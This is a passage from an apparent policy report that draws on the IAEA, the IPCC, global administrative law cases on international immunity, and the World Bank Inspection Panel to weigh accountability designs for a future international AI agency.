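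Members can also put pressure on the Agency outside formal votes by threatening to withhold funding. In September 2025 Iran and several allies proposed a General Conference resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities. Western diplomats told reporters that the United States had raised the possibility of cutting its funding if the resolution passed and the Agency moved to curtail Israel's rights, according to Newsday. Iran withdrew the draft at the last minute. It said it did so out of goodwill and at the request of several members, and the senior US diplomat in Vienna said the draft would have lost heavily anyway, so the threat may not have been decisive. But it was credible, because a member loses its vote only when its unpaid dues reach two years' contributions, so a large contributor can withhold money for a long time and keep voting.

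But the United States does not always get the outcome it wants. A year later, Iran won a seat on the Conference's General Committee despite US efforts to prevent it, according to Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026).

### Why the rules seldom change

Members can change the Board's composition by amending the Statute. Two-thirds of those present and voting at the General Conference must approve the amendment, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it under their own constitutional procedures, which often involve a legislature. The amendment binds every member once it takes effect, although a state that does not accept it may withdraw.

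In 1999 the Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board. Murphy still described a Board of 35 nations in 2026, so the change has apparently not come into force. The Agency had 180 members in September 2025, so an amendment would need 120 acceptances, and 61 governments could keep it from taking effect by doing nothing. They may not even object to it. A ministry that sees little benefit in a larger Board has little reason to complete the paperwork promptly.

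An IAEA booklet of the Statute lists earlier amendments that came into force, including one to the rule on Board seats. But the founders of an AI agency should still expect their first voting rules to last for decades. To keep the rules up to date with the technology, they would do better to let the board change some of them by an ordinary vote, or to require a fresh decision at fixed intervals.

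### Whether member control is enough

Defenders of this system can argue that it needs no outside checks. In their view, governments see what the Agency does because it reports to them, and they will use their control over its leader and its money if something goes wrong. Governments also represent the people its work affects. If all of this is true, an ombudsman or a special court would add expense and delay but little protection.

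Member governments receive regular reports on the Agency's work but cannot always check them. The Director General reports to the Board's quarterly meetings, and the Conference receives an annual report and can request others. These are mostly the secretariat's own accounts of its work, and confidentiality can keep the underlying data from members. A government with a large intelligence service can compare the Agency's conclusions with its own, but governments with fewer resources have to trust the staff or their allies. The roughly 145 members without a Board seat see less than those on the Board, and the public sees even less. It learned the results of several votes on Iran from diplomats who had been in closed meetings. An AI agency's work would probably be even harder for members to check, because few governments could repeat a technical evaluation of a leading model.

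Members' willingness to use their powers is harder to judge. The votes on Iran show that a majority will act against a fellow member over the objections of two great powers. They are weak evidence of whether that majority would discipline the secretariat, whose work it praised. A better test came in September 2026, when the Conference failed to agree on any of its five usual resolutions, according to a statement by Russia's mission reported by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. These resolutions set the secretariat's priorities on safeguards, safety, security and other subjects. Without them, the staff presumably carry on under earlier instructions, so a quarrel among the members leaves the secretariat with more discretion.

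The Board may seldom need to punish a Director General who knows that it could. Bovens's definition of accountability allows for this, since it requires only that consequences be possible. The threat of punishment is a plausible check on conduct that most members would condemn, such as theft. It is a much weaker check on conduct that helps the majority at one member's expense, because the majority has little reason to punish a Director General who favours it.

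That difficulty also undermines the claim that governments share the interests of those affected. Iran is a member of the Agency, but it could not outvote the states that accused it, and an official who wronged it would answer to a Board that those states helped to lead. Individuals are in a weaker position than Iran. If an inspector wrongly accused a technician of hiding material, the technician would need a government to take up the case, and that government might prefer to sacrifice the technician. With AI, the gap between the interests of governments and those of the people affected would be wider. Halting a model could harm its developer's employees and customers in dozens of countries, some of them not members of the agency, and letting it continue could endanger people who had never heard of it.

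Control by member governments therefore works well against a secretariat that defies most of them, but it gives poor protection to anyone whom most of them are content to ignore.

### A "most advanced" rule for AI

An AI agency could copy the IAEA and reserve board seats for the leading states in the field. The United States and China would qualify, but the remaining seats would be contested. The IAEA's Statute counts the production of raw materials as part of being advanced in atomic energy, which helps uranium producers. If an AI agency counted chips in the same way, countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could claim a seat without having a leading model. If it counted only models, one successful company might win its government a seat, and that government would then have a strong reason to protect the company from the agency.

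The rule would assure a voice to the states with the most to lose, which might otherwise refuse to join, and their experts could challenge weak technical work. Yearly designation would also let the board respond when a country caught up or fell behind. But the outgoing board would make that judgement, so its members would be ranking themselves against their competitors.

On an AI agency's board modelled on the IAEA's, the advanced states would hold 13 of 35 seats. They could lose an ordinary vote to the other 22 members, as Russia and China have lost votes over Iran, but together they could block the budget with one vote to spare. They could also stop the board from deciding anything by staying away, because the remaining 22 members would fall short of the quorum of 24. The IAEA's designated states have been too divided to try this over Iran. The leading AI powers are rivals too, but they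 might find it easier to unite against an agency that proposed to slow down all of their developers at once.

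## Government review of expert findings: the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Scientists write its reports, and delegates of the member governments then go through each summary line by line until they agree on it. Governments therefore have more control over the text than at the IAEA, whose Board can accept or reject an inspector's finding but does not rewrite the report. Governments will find it awkward to dismiss sentences they have approved, but the review also gives them a chance to weaken or delete those sentences first.

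### How the IPCC makes a report

An appendix to the IPCC's principles sets out the steps for preparing a report (IPCC, 2013). First, experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The plenary, where every member government has a seat, then decides whether to commission the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget, so governments influence the report before it is written.

Three working groups produce the main reports, one on the physical science of climate change, one on its impacts, and one on mitigation, meaning ways to limit it. Each group has an elected bureau, led by co-chairs, that picks the authors. The bureau chooses mostly from lists that governments and observer organizations supply, but it can add experts known for their publications.

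Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it and must make sure the authors properly consider every substantive comment. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check whether the authors dismissed a good objection.

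Governments comment in writing once more on the Summary for Policymakers, a document of about 30 pages, before their delegates meet its authors to approve it. *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation, describes these sessions, which usually last about five days. Staff project the text on a screen, and delegates propose changes to the highlighted passage. The chair can send a persistent dispute to a smaller group, where the delegates concerned work on the wording with the summary's authors. Delegates are often still discussing the first paragraphs at the end of the second day, and the last session tends to run through the night.

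Approval is the strictest of the IPCC's three levels of endorsement.

| Term | How governments examine the text | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Line by line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Section by section | The longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings |
| Acceptance | As a whole | The full reports, including all their chapters |

By accepting a report, governments agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they do not endorse each sentence.

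Authors can refuse a change that would make the summary contradict the chapters, because the rules require the two to be consistent and the authors in the room judge whether new wording fits the evidence. The lead authors also remain responsible for the chapters. After governments accept the chapters, the authors may make only minor edits and the changes needed to match the approved summary, and they must list the latter in writing. But authors have no power to keep a sentence in the summary. If delegates cannot agree on a true and important finding, they can make it vaguer or drop it, since leaving it out does not make the summary inconsistent with the chapters.

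Under the IPCC's principles (2013), members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a government that disagrees with a report can have its view recorded, so no government has a formal veto. But a persistent objector has a lot of influence, because chairs want agreement and time is short. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia's repeated objections delayed the summary on physical science, while its delegation exchanged notes with the industry lobbyist Don Pearlman.

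### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts falsely stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In January 2010 the IPCC conceded that the estimate was poorly substantiated. Because the claim was in a chapter and not in the Summary for Policymakers, governments had accepted it as part of a very long report without discussing it. The main safeguard against such errors was review by the authors and expert reviewers, who failed to catch this one.

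The following month the IPCC (2010) defended its procedures, citing four sources of integrity: broad teams of authors, comprehensive use of the literature, two rounds of review, and governments' word-by-word approval of the summaries. It argued that together these left little room for a few individuals to shape the message. This is a fair reply to a charge of bias but a weaker one to a charge of carelessness, since a large team can miss a bad source if each member assumes somebody else has checked it.

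In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had created to advise international bodies, to review the IPCC independently. In August the Council recommended that review editors use their authority more fully, and that the IPCC adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy and create an executive committee to act for the plenary between sessions. Governments finished responding in June 2012, according to the IPCC (2012). By then they had adopted rules on conflicts of interest, a communications strategy, an executive committee and a protocol for correcting errors. The Council had proposed that the committee include independent members, some from outside climate science, but governments filled it with the IPCC's own office-holders. The review led to better rules but did not create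 a permanent outside overseer.

The error protocol obliges the IPCC to look into an outsider's complaint, a duty that the UN's Scientific Panel on AI does not have. The claimant writes to the IPCC's secretariat, which passes the claim to the current co-chairs of the working group concerned. If they and their bureau agree that it has no merit, the case ends. Otherwise they consult the chapter's authors. If the authors deny the error, the co-chairs have two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to respond. If the group finds an error but cannot agree on a correction with the authors and the bureau, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint an independent committee of at least three experts who had no part in the report. That committee has two months to answer. These four limits alone add up to eight months.

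The protocol covers only errors of fact that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. It excludes new research and differences of opinion. The claimant learns the result but cannot appeal it, and the bureau that decides is part of the organization that made the mistake. Even so, the glacier claim would have qualified easily, and a critic could have gotten an answer without newspaper coverage.

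### What governments removed in Berlin

In Berlin in April 2014, governments approved the summary on mitigation for the IPCC's fifth assessment only after removing material that grouped countries and compared their emissions, though it remained in the underlying report. Diplomats were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and a chart showing which group was to blame could affect how much each country would have to do.

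*The Politics of Approval* reproduces comments that governments had sent on the draft, which show that both sides had serious points. One developed country said it was biased to state that developed countries bore much of the causal responsibility. It cited an estimate that they had produced 52% of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010, against 48% for developing countries. China complained that the draft concentrated on the decade from 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person. Changing the start date or dividing by population could change which countries looked most responsible, even if all the figures were correct.

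Some of the report's authors disagreed in *Science* that July about what had happened. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regarded the deletions as a loss to policymakers and wanted better ways of grouping countries. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha stressed that how data is presented can favour one side in a negotiation. They described country grouping as "perhaps the single most contentious issue" because it was linked to national commitments under the new agreement.

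Dubash and his colleagues explain the governments' behaviour better, but their argument doesn't justify deleting the material. If every way of grouping countries favours someone, the summary could have shown several groupings, with the reasons for each. Deletion favoured the countries that preferred no comparison, and it was the easiest outcome to reach because governments didn't have to agree on a replacement. An AI report would face the same difficulty if it grouped countries by how strictly they regulate developers, or by how many dangerous models their companies had released.

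### Who shapes the summaries

Governments are formally equal in the IPCC but do not have equal influence. *The Politics of Approval* counted how often each government was mentioned in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*'s summaries of the sessions that approved the three working group reports of the sixth assessment. Only 29 governments and the European Union appeared more than 20 times. The EU and its members (24%), India (15%), Saudi Arabia (11%) and the United States (9%) together accounted for 59% of recorded interventions.

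Small delegations are at a disadvantage. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one approval session for a synthesis report, 104 sent a single delegate on average, and one person cannot follow two side meetings at once. Countries also differ in how much they prepare. In a 2009 IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that answered had carried out no national review of recent IPCC reports, compared with one in eight developed countries. According to the study, the true share among developing countries is probably much higher, since countries that took no part in reviews were probably less likely to answer.

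The drafting is also concentrated. For the fifth and sixth assessments, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. Approval therefore lets developing countries contest a text written mostly by experts from richer countries. India's high count fits this explanation, since its delegations to synthesis approvals averaged fewer than three people.

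These figures measure who spoke, but not whose changes survived or whether those changes made the summary less accurate. One government might intervene 30 times to correct ambiguous wording, while another might remove a major finding with one objection. Answering those questions would require comparing each draft with the approved text sentence by sentence and having independent experts judge which changes departed from the evidence.

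### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments can also put pressure on the IPCC without changing the text of its reports. Since January 2024, they have failed to agree at six consecutive in-person sessions on when the working groups should publish their parts of the seventh assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this schedule. They argue that a longer one would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part.

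That argument has some merit, because many governments struggle to review a draft at all. But the delay would also keep new findings on impacts and mitigation out of a negotiation where these countries have large interests, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more to each country.

The proposals differ only slightly. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that delegates had reached in Addis Ababa in October.

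| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Governments have argued about the schedule for almost three years, although the slowest option would delay the final report by at most ten months compared with the fastest. Even the fastest options would deliver two of the three reports after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, but before the climate summit that concludes the stocktake later that year.

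The October session also failed to agree a budget, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that a resumed online session settled the 2027 budget early on 4 December but postponed talks on the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

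The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have already got what they wanted, without a vote or a decision in their favour. The IPCC's principles refer procedural questions without consensus to the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for voting, and a publication schedule is arguably procedural. But members that forced a vote would risk losing the cooperation of large countries whose agreement they need for the summaries.

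### Whether an AI panel should copy the IPCC

Approval is useful when governments later have to act together. A delegate who objects to a finding in climate negotiations can be reminded that their own government approved it, and according to Carbon Brief's earlier *Q&A*, the fifth assessment has been credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. But the commitment is political and can lapse. The United States withdrew from the IPCC after years of approving its summaries.

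The time this takes is a serious drawback for AI. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, so even if its first report appeared in April 2028, almost five years would have passed. A summary of AI capabilities on that schedule would mostly describe systems that developers had already replaced. Some of the delay is avoidable, because the two main reviews need only about 16 weeks in total. But 16 weeks would still have taken up most of the time between the start of the UN Scientific Panel's terms in February 2026 and its preliminary report in July. A shorter text would not necessarily solve the problem, since the IPCC allows five to seven working days for a synthesis report whose summary is only five to ten pages long.

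Governments can question the UN Scientific Panel on AI but do not approve its report, so the Panel can publish faster than the IPCC. The lack of government approval also makes it easier for a government to disown the findings and leaves the Panel with weaker safeguards against error.

Much of the IPCC's quality control does not depend on government approval. An AI panel could invite written comments from governments and experts for a few weeks, publish them with the authors' replies, appoint review editors, and investigate alleged errors under a fixed deadline, and still leave the final wording to its experts. The IPCC already does something similar with its technical papers, which draw on completed assessments. Governments comment on these papers, but the authors finalize them in consultation with the IPCC's bureau, which acts as an editorial board. A footnote can record views that the text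 doesn't adequately reflect.

The case against line-by-line approval is even stronger for a body whose findings could lead it to halt a developer's work. The developer's home government would have an incentive to soften any sentence that could justify a halt, and under a consensus rule it could hold up the whole report until other governments gave way. Governments could still control the response by voting on what to do about findings they cannot edit, as they do at the IAEA.

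## Global administrative law, and why national courts rarely reach international bodies

Governments can outvote the IAEA's secretariat and rewrite the IPCC's summaries, but a person harmed by an international body has no vote in either. In a national system, that person could ask a court to review the body's decision. Global administrative law is an attempt to provide comparable checks on international bodies, even though there is no world parliament to write the rules. The main obstacle is legal immunity, which keeps most of these bodies out of national courts.

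### Global governance as administration

*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) argues that much of what international bodies do is administration in the ordinary sense. A committee that sets a food standard or puts a name on a sanctions list is making rules or deciding cases, as a national agency does, rather than negotiating a treaty or settling a dispute between states. It should therefore meet the standards that national law commonly applies to agencies: transparency, participation, reasons for decisions, respect for legal limits, and effective review. The paper defines global administrative law as the principles and practices that hold global bodies to these standards.

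Kingsbury and colleagues argue that some global bodies have too much discretion to count as mere agents of states. They therefore reject the familiar defence that global bodies answer to states, whose governments answer to voters and courts. They also argue that global rules often leave national authorities little real choice about how to carry them out, and so reject another familiar defence, that domestic law can control whatever national officials do abroad.

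They distinguish five types of global administration, which often overlap in practice.

| Type | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International | A formal organization of states | The UN Security Council's sanctions committees |
| Network | National officials who cooperate informally | The Basel Committee of bank supervisors |
| Distributed | National regulators acting under a global regime | Environmental agencies that carry out climate agreements |
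| Hybrid | Governments and private actors together | ICANN |
| Private | Private bodies with regulatory functions | The International Organization for Standardization |

WAICO would belong to the first type and the network of AI safety institutes to the second. If countries agreed on a global limit on AI training and left enforcement to their own regulators, that would be distributed administration.

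The source of the standards' legal force is harder to identify. Treaties seldom deal with administrative procedure, and those that do usually bind states, not organizations. Customary law comes mainly from what states do. General principles of law require a high degree of agreement among legal systems. Kingsbury and colleagues therefore suggest reviving the old idea of *ius gentium*, a law that could develop from the practice of many kinds of bodies as well as from agreements between states. They admit that this leaves open whose practice counts and how much of it would make a rule.

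Practice is uneven. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, lets governments comment before it lists their countries as uncooperative. Athletes accused of doping are entitled to written reasons and an appeal. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal chance to be heard. But global bodies that write general rules seldom have to explain them, and national systems often relax their standards for security matters. An AI agency would handle information about dangerous capabilities, so its staff could readily argue for similar treatment.

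Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, argued that global regulators tend to give more weight to powerful states and well-organized economic actors than to weakly organized groups and vulnerable individuals, whom he calls "the disregarded". According to the summary of his argument in *Response to Richard Stewart, Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014), many of the disregarded do not take part because they cannot easily follow the process or because they live in developing countries. His possible remedies are stronger domestic oversight of international processes, better governance within the regulators, and an overarching global regime to make the regulators responsive.

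A right to comment may do little on its own for people whose interests are disregarded. If an AI agency invited comments on a technical standard for testing models, developers could assign staff to reply within days, but the people a badly tested model might harm would probably never hear of the consultation.

### The cholera claims against the United Nations

Participation and reasons come before a decision. Review comes afterwards, and the cholera epidemic in Haiti shows how completely it can fail.

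In October 2010 UN peacekeepers arrived in Haiti from Nepal, where there had been a cholera outbreak. Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, wrote in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2016) that a sanitation contractor emptied the waste tanks at the peacekeepers' camp, found the septic pit full and dumped the waste, which flowed into the Artibonite River. By May 2016 the UN had recorded 779,212 cholera infections and 9,145 deaths.

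Section 2 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. In return, Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, such as claims over contracts or injuries, so victims who cannot go to court are meant to have another way to settle their claims.

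In November 2011 about 5,000 victims asked the UN for a fair hearing, compensation, preventive measures and a public apology. After 16 months, the UN's top lawyer replied that their claims were "not receivable". The lawyer said they did not count as private-law claims under Section 29 because considering them would involve a review of "political and policy matters". The victims then asked for a mediator or a meeting, and the UN refused both.

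Alston found this reasoning wholly unconvincing. The victims alleged that the UN had failed to screen its troops or manage its waste, a claim similar to one against a company for polluting a stream. The UN had often handled negligence claims over traffic accidents. Almost any injury claim could raise questions about internal policy, so the UN's test could exclude nearly all of them. A former UN official who had handled such claims for ten years could recall only one other rejection on this ground, over lead poisoning in camps in Kosovo. The UN never published the legal opinion behind its position.

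The victims then sued in New York. The UN did not appear, but the US government argued on its behalf that it was immune. The Second Circuit's *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), an appeals court ruling, rejected the victims' three main arguments:

- The victims argued that immunity depends on the UN's offering a settlement procedure. The court replied that Section 2 names only one exception, an express waiver, and that no conditional wording links it to Section 29.
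- They argued that the UN had broken the treaty and so lost its benefits. The court held that individuals could not raise a breach unless a state had objected, and no state had.
- They argued that immunity violated American plaintiffs' constitutional right of access to the courts. The court answered that legal immunities are older than the Constitution and firmly embedded in American law.

The treaty's wording strongly supported the court's ruling, but the ruling left the victims with nobody to enforce the UN's duty to settle claims. The UN itself decides whether a claim falls under Section 29, and if it wrongly refuses one, the victims need a government to protest. In this case, the most influential member state took the UN's side.

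Officials feared that accepting responsibility would weaken the UN's immunity from suit, strain its finances and discourage future peacekeeping. These were serious concerns, since claims from hundreds of thousands of people could cost a great deal. Alston replied that the UN could compensate people voluntarily without giving up its immunity. The General Assembly had also set financial limits on peacekeeping claims in 1998, so the UN could have paid compensation without facing unlimited damages.

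Publicity achieved more than the lawsuit. After a draft of Alston's report leaked in August 2016, the UN announced that it was preparing a new approach. In December the Secretary-General apologized publicly and launched a $400 million plan to end cholera and help those most affected, according to *Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy* by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The clinic argued that the plan still denied victims their right to compensation.

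The plan also depended on donations. By the end of 2025, the UN's trust fund for the response had received $21.9 million from donors, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). That is about 5% of the original target, or $28 for each recorded infection, and nearly half came from the US aid agency. Donors gave nothing in 2025, and the fund ended the year with 56 cents. It passed its money to UN bodies such as UNICEF, not directly to victims. In 2020, UN human rights experts called the promises "illusory" because of the shortfalls, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Rights group blasts UN for Haiti cholera inaction* (2020). In Bovens's terms, the UN had eventually given an account and suffered damage to its reputation, but nobody could make it pay.

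### What happened after the Supreme Court's ruling in Jam

Some organizations have weaker protection than the UN. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private businesses, helped finance a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Its loan required the owner to meet environmental standards. Local residents, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They alleged that the IFC had negligently released the money without making sure the plant complied, and that the plant had damaged their environment, health and livelihoods.

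The case depended on a US statute of 1945 that gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but later US law allowed suits over many of their commercial activities. The lower courts held that the IFC kept the broader immunity of 1945. In February 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed, ruling by seven votes to one that organizations covered by the statute have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*.

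The residents still lost, because the exception for commercial activity required them to show that their suit was based on commercial activity in the United States, or on an act there connected with such activity elsewhere. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, held that the core of their complaint was the plant's construction and operation in India, and that the IFC's decisions in Washington had only helped make that conduct possible. The court relied on an earlier case in which a traveller bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured boarding a train in Austria. It reasoned that paying out the loan, like selling the pass, was not wrongful in itself. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

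The comparison with the rail pass is debatable, because a ticket seller has no duty to supervise the railway, while the residents complained that the IFC had set conditions and failed to enforce them. But the ruling stands, and it makes the 2019 decision much less useful to people harmed by a project that an organization only finances or supervises.

The Supreme Court's decision did change some cases. In one suit, a district court denied the Pan American Health Organization immunity on one claim, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Scope of Immunity for International Organizations Comes Under Scrutiny*. The organization appealed.

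An AI agency would benefit from both limits on the exception. Ordering a developer to stop training a model is regulation, not trade, so a court would probably not treat it as commercial activity. If the agency negligently approved a model that then caused injuries abroad, a US court might well find that the core of that complaint lay abroad too.

Founders who want the agency to be open to lawsuits would have to say so clearly in its treaty. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (IFC), the plaintiffs relied on a treaty provision stating that "actions may be brought" against the IFC, but the D.C. Circuit held that the IFC had not waived its immunity to their suit.

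### Why host governments should not control immunity

A lawsuit against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, shows why organizations defend their immunity strongly. Plaintiffs in New York accused the agency of enabling Hamas's attack on Israel. The Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was immune, but in April 2025 the Trump administration said it was not, according to WTOP's *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas' deadly attack on Israel* (2025).

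The judge gave little weight to either statement and held that the 1946 convention "unambiguously grants immunity" to UNRWA as a UN body, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. Because the convention applied, the court did not need to consider the 1945 statute at issue in Jam, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) explains. The plaintiffs appealed. UNRWA was also defending a second suit, in Washington, where the US government had again submitted its views, according to a court filing by the agency (2026).

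If immunity changed with each administration, a host government could threaten an organization with lawsuits whenever it disliked the organization's work. The danger would be acute for an AI agency, because the leading developers would most likely sue it in their home countries. The need to protect the agency from such pressure is a good reason to keep claims out of a single country's courts, but it does not justify leaving an injured person with nowhere to bring a claim.

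The European Court of Human Rights has tried to reconcile these aims. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two workers wanted German courts to hear their employment claim against the European Space Agency. The European Court accepted the agency's immunity, but an important factor was that the workers had other reasonable ways to protect their rights, including a procedure inside the agency. Kingsbury and colleagues point out that this approach gives organizations a reason to create adequate procedures of their own. The Second Circuit, interpreting a different treaty, gave the UN no such incentive.

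### How a court can change a global body's procedure indirectly

A court that cannot review an international body may still be able to review the national or regional law that carries out that body's decisions. Courts did this with the Security Council's sanctions against people it suspected of links to terrorism.

A Council committee put three Swedish citizens of Somali descent on its sanctions list, and the European Union applied the sanctions through a regulation. The men challenged the regulation in a European court, arguing that the Council had targeted them by mistake and without due process. In May 2002 the court saw no urgency and refused to suspend the regulation while the case continued, but it left the main question open. Soon afterwards, the committee removed two of the men from the list and created a general procedure for requesting removal.

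The court had not ruled against the Council, but the case created a risk that the sanctions would become unenforceable across the EU. Kingsbury and colleagues regard the new procedure as partly a response to such court challenges, though diplomatic pressure may also have contributed. They also call the procedure "highly problematic" because it gave the listed people no procedural rights of their own. A person who wanted to come off the list had to persuade a government to take up the case, as a technician wrongly accused by an IAEA inspector would.

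Bosnia's Constitutional Court claimed a more direct power of review in 2000. The High Representative, an international official, had far-reaching powers in Bosnia under the 1995 peace agreement. The court held that when he in effect acted as a domestic official, it could review whether his acts complied with Bosnia's constitution.

AI developers could use similar cases to check an agency's orders. An order to stop training would probably take effect through a national regulator, whose decision the developer could challenge in its home courts. People who feared a model that the agency had allowed to continue would have a harder time, because there might be no national decision to challenge. Indirect review through national courts would therefore tend to protect developers more than the public.

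Review by national courts could also produce conflicting results. One country's courts might uphold a halt that another's strike down, which would give developers a reason to move to the second country. Kingsbury and colleagues warn that differing national controls can make common regulation difficult, and that powerful states have more influence over global administration than weak ones.

### Whether the standards are Western, and whether they are law

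The most far-reaching criticism is that better procedures could strengthen an unjust system. In a 2004 article, the legal scholar B. S. Chimni described international institutions as an "imperial global state in the making". On this view, they serve rich northern countries and dominant economic classes at the expense of the global South. Holding hearings and giving written reasons for their decisions would make them look fairer without changing who benefits.

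Kingsbury and colleagues call the charge of imperialism plausible and accept that their project might help legitimate the existing order. They reply that describing global bodies as administrators also makes those bodies' power easier to see and resist. A developing country that has to rewrite its laws to get a loan can ask why the lender does not follow comparable rules itself. Greater accountability might also give excluded groups a starting point for seeking larger reforms. But they concede that most current proposals would mainly help northern populations, companies and states, and that giving developing countries an effective role in global administration may be more urgent than adding another procedure for wealthy ones.

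A related objection is that the standards come from Europe and the United States. They do, but the objection is weaker for some standards than for others. A rule that staff must stay within the powers that member states gave them does not require a liberal society. An individual's right to challenge a government's decision is more contentious, and Kingsbury and colleagues accept that stronger versions of their approach may work only among countries with similar values. WAICO's signatories are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, so the rules of procedure it writes could be a test of how widely the less demanding standards appeal.

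Critics can also question whether global administrative law is law at all. The founders of the field acknowledge that its sources are uncertain, and *Global Governance and Global Administrative Law in the International Legal Order* (Kingsbury and Krisch, 2006) introduced a set of papers that were often critical of the idea. Defenders can answer that rules sometimes change behaviour without formal legal force, as the Basel Committee's banking standards do. This answer is less useful to a family in Haiti that needs compensation than to a bank that needs the confidence of other regulators.

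The founders of an AI agency could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the standards into its treaty. They could require the agency to hear those affected by its orders and give reasons for them, and let an independent tribunal decide injury claims, including whether a claim is admissible. Compulsory contributions from members could fund the awards, so that compensation would not depend on voluntary donations after a disaster.

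## Complaints by affected people: the World Bank Inspection Panel

People who believe that a World Bank project has harmed them can ask the Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate, even if their own government opposes them. The Panel decides whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether people suffered as a result. It cannot order a remedy, so complainants who prove their case may still receive very little. Haiti's cholera victims had no such body to turn to at the UN.

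### Why the Bank created the Panel

In the 1980s the Bank lent money for the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, which would displace many thousands of people. A movement called Narmada Bachao Andolan fought the project. In 1992 an independent review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, concluded that the Bank had failed to follow its own policies on resettlement and the environment. In 1993 the Bank's executive directors, who represent member governments and together form its Board, created the Inspection Panel.

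The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) describes the Panel as a political concession that these communities extracted and that management and several member states never fully accepted. More than thirty development and finance institutions have nonetheless followed with their own complaint mechanisms for affected people, according to *Reflections on the Launch of the Inspection Panel and People-Centered Accountability* (Hunter, 2025).

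### How a complaint proceeds

Under the current rules, set out in a March resolution (World Bank, 2025), a complaint must come from at least two people who share a common interest and are in the country that borrowed the money. A local representative may act for them, but a foreign one may do so only if the complainants cannot find suitable help locally and the Board agrees. An executive director may also request an investigation in special cases, and the Board can order one at any time.

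Complainants must assert that the Bank seriously violated its operational policies and that the violation has harmed them or probably will. They must also have raised the problem with management and found the response inadequate. The Panel does not hear complaints about the borrower's conduct alone or about procurement. For projects that the Board has approved since September 2020, the Panel accepts complaints until 15 months after the loan closes.

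The Panel judges the Bank only by the Bank's own policies. If staff followed every policy, a family that lost its farm to a Bank-financed road has no case, however unfair the loss. The Panel also measures harm against what would have happened without the project. A villager who never got a job the project had promised would not usually count as harmed, because they are no worse off than they would have been without it.

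| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the complaint | Management | 21 business days |
| Recommendation on whether to investigate | Panel | 21 business days |
| Authorization | Board | The Board's normal period for circulating papers |
| Offer of mediation | Dispute Resolution Service | 30 business days |
| Mediation, if both sides agree to it | Complainants and borrower | 12 months, extendable to 18 |
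| Investigation, if there is no settlement | Panel | The Panel decides |
| Action plan | Management | Six weeks after the findings |

The fixed time limits before mediation or an investigation add up to 72 business days, or more than 14 weeks. If mediation then runs for 18 months and fails, the Panel starts work about 21 months after the complaint.

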